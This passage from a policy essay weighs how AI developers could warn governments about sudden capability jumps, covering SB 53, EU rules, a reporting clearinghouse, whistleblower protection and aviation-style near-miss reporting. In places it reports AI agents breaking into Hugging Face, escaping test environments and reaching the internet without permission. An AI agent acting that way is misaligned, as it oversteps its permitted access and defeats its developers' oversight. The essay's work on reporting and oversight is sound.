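None of these rules clearly requires a developer to report an unexpected ability before an incident or a release. California's legislators seem to have had such reports in mind, since they wrote that timely reporting would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". But three of the law's four kinds of incident apply only after someone has been harmed, and the fourth concerns a model's deceptive behaviour, not its abilities. Anthropic's discovery of Mythos Preview's hacking skill would not have qualified. The Hugging Face break-in probably wouldn't have either, unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that met the fourth definition.

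The summaries on internal use come closest, because a large developer has to send them even if it never releases the model. But a company that finds a jump just after filing one could wait about 13 weeks before mentioning it. In the basic example of usable time, officials hear after four weeks and have 14 weeks left for defence. If they heard after 13 weeks, they would have only five. The summary also goes to a state emergency office, which would have to pass it to federal testers.

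The EU's notification can come before release, but in practice it depends mainly on whether the computing power used to train a model passes a threshold. Every frontier model passes it, so a notification doesn't show which models have made a jump. Developers who have signed the code also send the AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time of release, and update it if the risks change materially. These rules may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use.

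The United States once had a stronger duty under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required companies to report some test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that the order's legal basis was in doubt, because it used a power that had previously supported only limited surveys of the defence industry.

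A lasting duty would therefore need an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service describes a draft bill that would set out security testing for frontier models. Testing before release would reveal more jumps, but it would still come late if staff had already used the model for months.

A better trigger would be the discovery itself. Developers could file a forecast before each large training run and report within 72 hours any result that arrived, say, at least six months earlier than forecast. A company could avoid reports by filing an inflated forecast, but predicting a very capable model would itself give officials a useful strategic warning.

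### A clearinghouse for dangerous abilities

O’Brien and colleagues designed a reporting system after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, research and civil society. They borrowed from the way security researchers privately report software flaws so that someone can fix them before attackers find out. "Dual-use" abilities are ones that could serve both attack and defence. A report would pass through five steps:

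1. A finder, such as a developer, an outside tester or an independent researcher, discovers the ability and reports it on a standard form.
2. A government coordinator sorts the reports by type and urgency.
3. The coordinator passes each serious one to the agency that leads a working group on that danger, such as CISA for hacking.
4. The agency checks the result and brings in defenders, including other agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators. The most severe threats go to the president and the National Security Council.
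5. If no agency owns the danger, as with a model that can copy itself and operate alone, the coordinator manages it until someone else can.

They estimated that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually. At the upper end, each person would handle just over one report a week.

Their worked example closely resembles what happened in 2026. Partway through training, a company finds that its model has become much better at hacking and tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA verifies the result, and agencies use the model to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. A year later an adversary develops a similar model, but the adversary's attacks have little effect.

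CISA couldn't verify anything for about two months because it lacked full access to Mythos Preview, and a comparable open model appeared in much less than a year. A clearinghouse would therefore need a guaranteed right to test the model, or it would mostly forward claims that nobody could check.

The system's main strength is that anyone who finds a dangerous ability would know where to report it. A company could also maintain one relationship with the government instead of a dozen. But many of the experts thought current definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague, which can lead worried companies to report everything and cautious ones to report too little. Several also warned that a system built around sudden jumps would miss danger that accumulates in small steps.

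O'Brien and colleagues considered the Bureau of Industry and Security, CISA, the Energy Department and the institute that later became CAISI as possible hosts. CAISI has the right expertise, and its lack of regulatory power should make companies more willing to talk to it. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary restricted Anthropic's models in June. CISA has more experience working with infrastructure operators, but in 2026 it was badly short of staff. CAISI seems the better choice if Congress gives it some independence from the secretary.

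### A weekly council, or regular interviews

Jen Easterly's weekly council would rely less on forms and would report to one senior official. It would suit evidence that looks minor until someone puts it together, such as the FBI and CIA reports of 2001. Because the council would meet every week, officials would also not have to decide whether each item was alarming enough to call a meeting.

A weekly meeting delays the average report by only three or four days, which rarely matters outside an emergency. Having one official at the top is a larger risk. In 1973 Eli Zeira held a similar position above analysts who had most of the evidence, and he kept their doubts from the prime minister. The council should record dissenting estimates and send them upwards unchanged.

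Trump's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, already has part of this structure. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Trump told it to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. An official responsible for both may hesitate to pass on a warning that could slow the industry. Trump did not explain the task force's powers when he announced it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). None of its four leaders runs CAISI or CISA, so a warning would still need a reliable path from the testers to Clayton.

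Government specialists could also interview developers' staff regularly, asking every company the same questions: which recent result surprised you most, what do you expect from the next model, and what would you test if you had another month? People can describe a suspicion in conversation long before it would justify a formal report. Interviews would also pick up the gradual growth that a clearinghouse might miss. With monthly interviews, a surprise would go unreported for two weeks on average, compared with six or seven weeks with quarterly filings.

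Interviews depend on candour, though. A company can choose who attends and have a lawyer in the room, and an official without technical training may not recognise an evasive answer. Officials should pick some of the interviewees themselves and ask to see the test records behind important answers. Interviews are probably the easiest of the three proposals to start, because companies can agree to them without a new law. They are no use for urgent warnings, so a government that held them would still need somewhere for companies to report between meetings.

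### One recipient or several?

If a developer warns two offices that each have a 70% chance of acting on a sound warning, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one acts is 91%. But offices in the same administration aren't independent. In the spring, for example, agencies had to ask the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos. If half of each office's failures came from a White House decision that stopped both, the chance that at least one acts would fall to 82%.

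Extra recipients also bring risks. If each of five recipients independently has a 5% chance of leaking the warning, the chance that at least one leaks it is 23%. Shared responsibility can be worse than a leak, because each recipient may assume that another is acting. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, Admiral Kimmel and General Short each assumed that the other was taking precautions.

A developer can avoid most of this by making one office responsible for the response, sending copies to one or two others, and naming the responsible office in every copy. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues intended their coordinator to guarantee a minimum level of sharing, and they would let companies keep their direct contacts with other agencies.

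A warning about an AI's hacking ability should go to both the NSA and an agency whose only job is defence. The NSA knows more about hacking than any other US agency, but it attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones. It may therefore want to keep a newly discovered software flaw secret for its own use, even if a hospital needs it fixed.

### Secret or public?

A warning can help attackers by telling them that something is possible. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders keep their head start only while dangerous people either don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. If a company has a secure model that nobody else can match, attackers may still be unable to get such a model after an announcement. Publicity is more dangerous if an open model is weeks away from the same ability.

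Secrecy has drawbacks too. Outside experts can't correct a mistake they haven't seen, and companies or officials can hide an embarrassing result. The Congressional Research Service points out that a government file of sensitive details about frontier models would be a target for spies and criminals.

There is much less reason to keep the reporting rules secret than the reports themselves. Classifying test questions makes sense, because a developer could train a model on published ones. But a company can't easily follow a procedure it hasn't seen, and Nolan found that smaller developers were unhappy with the unpublished framework. In September, advocates wrote *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked Trump to release it. The government could publish who receives a warning, how long a review takes and how a company can object, without revealing any model's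 abilities.

California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but from 2027 it will publish an annual summary without names. For capability warnings, a government could keep the report secret for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and then publish a version without the dangerous details unless an official explained in writing why the government needed longer. A developer can publish a cryptographic hash of its report at the start so that it can later prove what it knew, as Anthropic did with the flaws Mythos Preview found.

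### Telling allies

An ally's testers provide a second opinion that the first government doesn't control. AISI's published results were among the best evidence about Mythos Preview, and an American official who distrusted Anthropic could read them. Attacks also cross borders, so a British hospital needs patches as much as an American one.

But each extra government adds people who could leak the warning or use the ability themselves. O'Brien and colleagues suggest sharing warnings with trusted intelligence partners, or through bodies that limit the spread of weapons. They also want the US government to show other countries that it does not intend to turn the ability into a weapon. That assurance would be hard to believe if the NSA were the main recipient of the warnings.

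Export rules could block the route when it is most needed. Under the June restriction, Anthropic would apparently have needed a licence to let AISI's foreign staff use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Developers and both governments should agree in advance on what AISI may receive. If a developer can't share the model, a description of the tests and results may still be useful.

### When the first recipient is hostile or constrained

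Anthropic gave its April warning while it was suing part of the government. Its position is not much easier now, because one of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who in October ruled out the company's return. Michael may still judge a warning fairly, but Anthropic would be unwise to depend on that.

A developer should agree on a chain of recipients before it has anything to report. The first might be a career specialist at CAISI, the second the national cyber director's office, and the third someone outside the administration, such as AISI or the leaders of a congressional committee. If nobody acknowledges the warning within two working days, the developer sends the same text to the next recipient, so that nobody suspects another recipient was told something different. Although Congress can't fix a vulnerable network itself, its members can ask an agency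 why it hasn't answered.

Some recipients are willing but constrained, as CISA was in the spring. The developer can ask such an office what it is allowed to accept, which may be a demonstration, a list of urgent patches or results from an outside tester. The tester can also give the evidence directly to officials, which helps when they distrust the company.

Developers should write their own warning before they enter a classified review. Once the government has classified its assessment, a developer probably can't share that assessment with allies or most congressional staff, but it should remain free to share results from its own tests.

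### Why a company may stay silent

Companies have understandable reasons not to warn governments. Officials may ask them to limit a release, as they did after OpenAI showed them GPT-5.6. Plaintiffs could later use a written warning to prove that the company knew about a danger. Customers may leave if they hear that a product is unsafe, and rivals may learn something if the warning leaks.

O'Brien and colleagues found some less obvious obstacles. A model might work out nuclear secrets by itself, and a tester who wrote them down could risk prosecution under laws meant for spies. Checking a result can also be a crime, for instance if the only way to prove that a model can design an illegal drug is to make the drug. Companies were also unsure whether antitrust law allowed them to share test results with one another. That uncertainty matters if several developers need to fix the same problem,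 but a private report to the government carries much less antitrust risk. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the new task force, could help by explaining which exchanges are safe, since he also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers.

Present penalties would do little to change a company's decision about whether to report, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a company thinks a report has a 30% chance of causing a month's delay, which would cost $100 million. Reporting then costs it $30 million on average. The $1 million maximum under California's SB 53 would be far too small to outweigh this, even if the law covered capability warnings and the state caught every violation. The law's penalties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so one violation can cost at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A fine of 3% of annual revenue,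 as in the EU, would be $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. A 10% chance of paying it would equal the average cost of reporting.

Governments can also make reporting cheaper. If officials convinced the company that a report had only a 5% chance of causing the delay, the average cost of reporting would fall to $5 million. Officials can't sensibly promise never to restrict a dangerous model, but they could promise written reasons, an end date for any restriction, and more time to reply than the 90 minutes Anthropic got in June.

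### Legal protection for reports

A law could stop courts and regulators from using a warning against the company that sent it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a model, because it protects organisations from liability when they share information about cyber threats in the way it requires.

The protection should cover the report but not the underlying conduct. Otherwise a company could release a model it knew was dangerous and avoid lawsuits by reporting it to the government. For example, a victim should still be able to use the company's test records as evidence, even if the warning based on them was inadmissible.

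SB 53 offers less than this. It keeps reports confidential and does not punish statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a company that sincerely raises a false alarm should be safe. But it gives the reports no general immunity, and California's attorney general can sue for the penalties and may also pass the reports to other agencies. A cautious lawyer would probably tell the company to report only what the law requires.

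Legal protection would help most with lawsuits and accidental crimes. It would do little about lost sales, and it can't make officials keep a secret. It would probably increase reports from companies that already want to warn governments, but not persuade a company that has decided to hide a jump.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can warn the government even if their company decides to hide a jump. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence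 that it would have punished them anyway.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a strange result during training may not qualify. Outside testers who are not employees seem not to be covered. An early sign of a jump may also be too uncertain to count as a "specific and substantial" danger. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

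A wider law would protect anyone, including contractors, who reports a test result to a government specialist in good faith. The specialist matters because staff on an ordinary government hotline may not understand why a benchmark score is alarming. Even with legal protection, most people will try their managers first and hesitate before risking their careers, so whistleblowing will often be slow.

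### Near misses in aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. The scheme does not protect pilots who report crimes or accidents.

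Anonymized reporting, as in aviation, would not work well for capability warnings. Only five to ten companies build the most advanced AI models, so readers could easily guess which one had reported a jump. Officials also need to know which company it was, because they can't test a model they can't identify. Aviation's scheme gets so many reports that patterns appear even if each one reveals little, whereas AI companies might send a few hundred a year.

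Anonymous reporting suits near misses in testing much better. If an agent escapes a test environment, other developers need to know how it got out, but they don't need the company's name. Mascellino reports that in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed tests in which their models had reached outside systems. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. A body like NASA could have passed that on, without naming OpenAI, to every company running similar tests.
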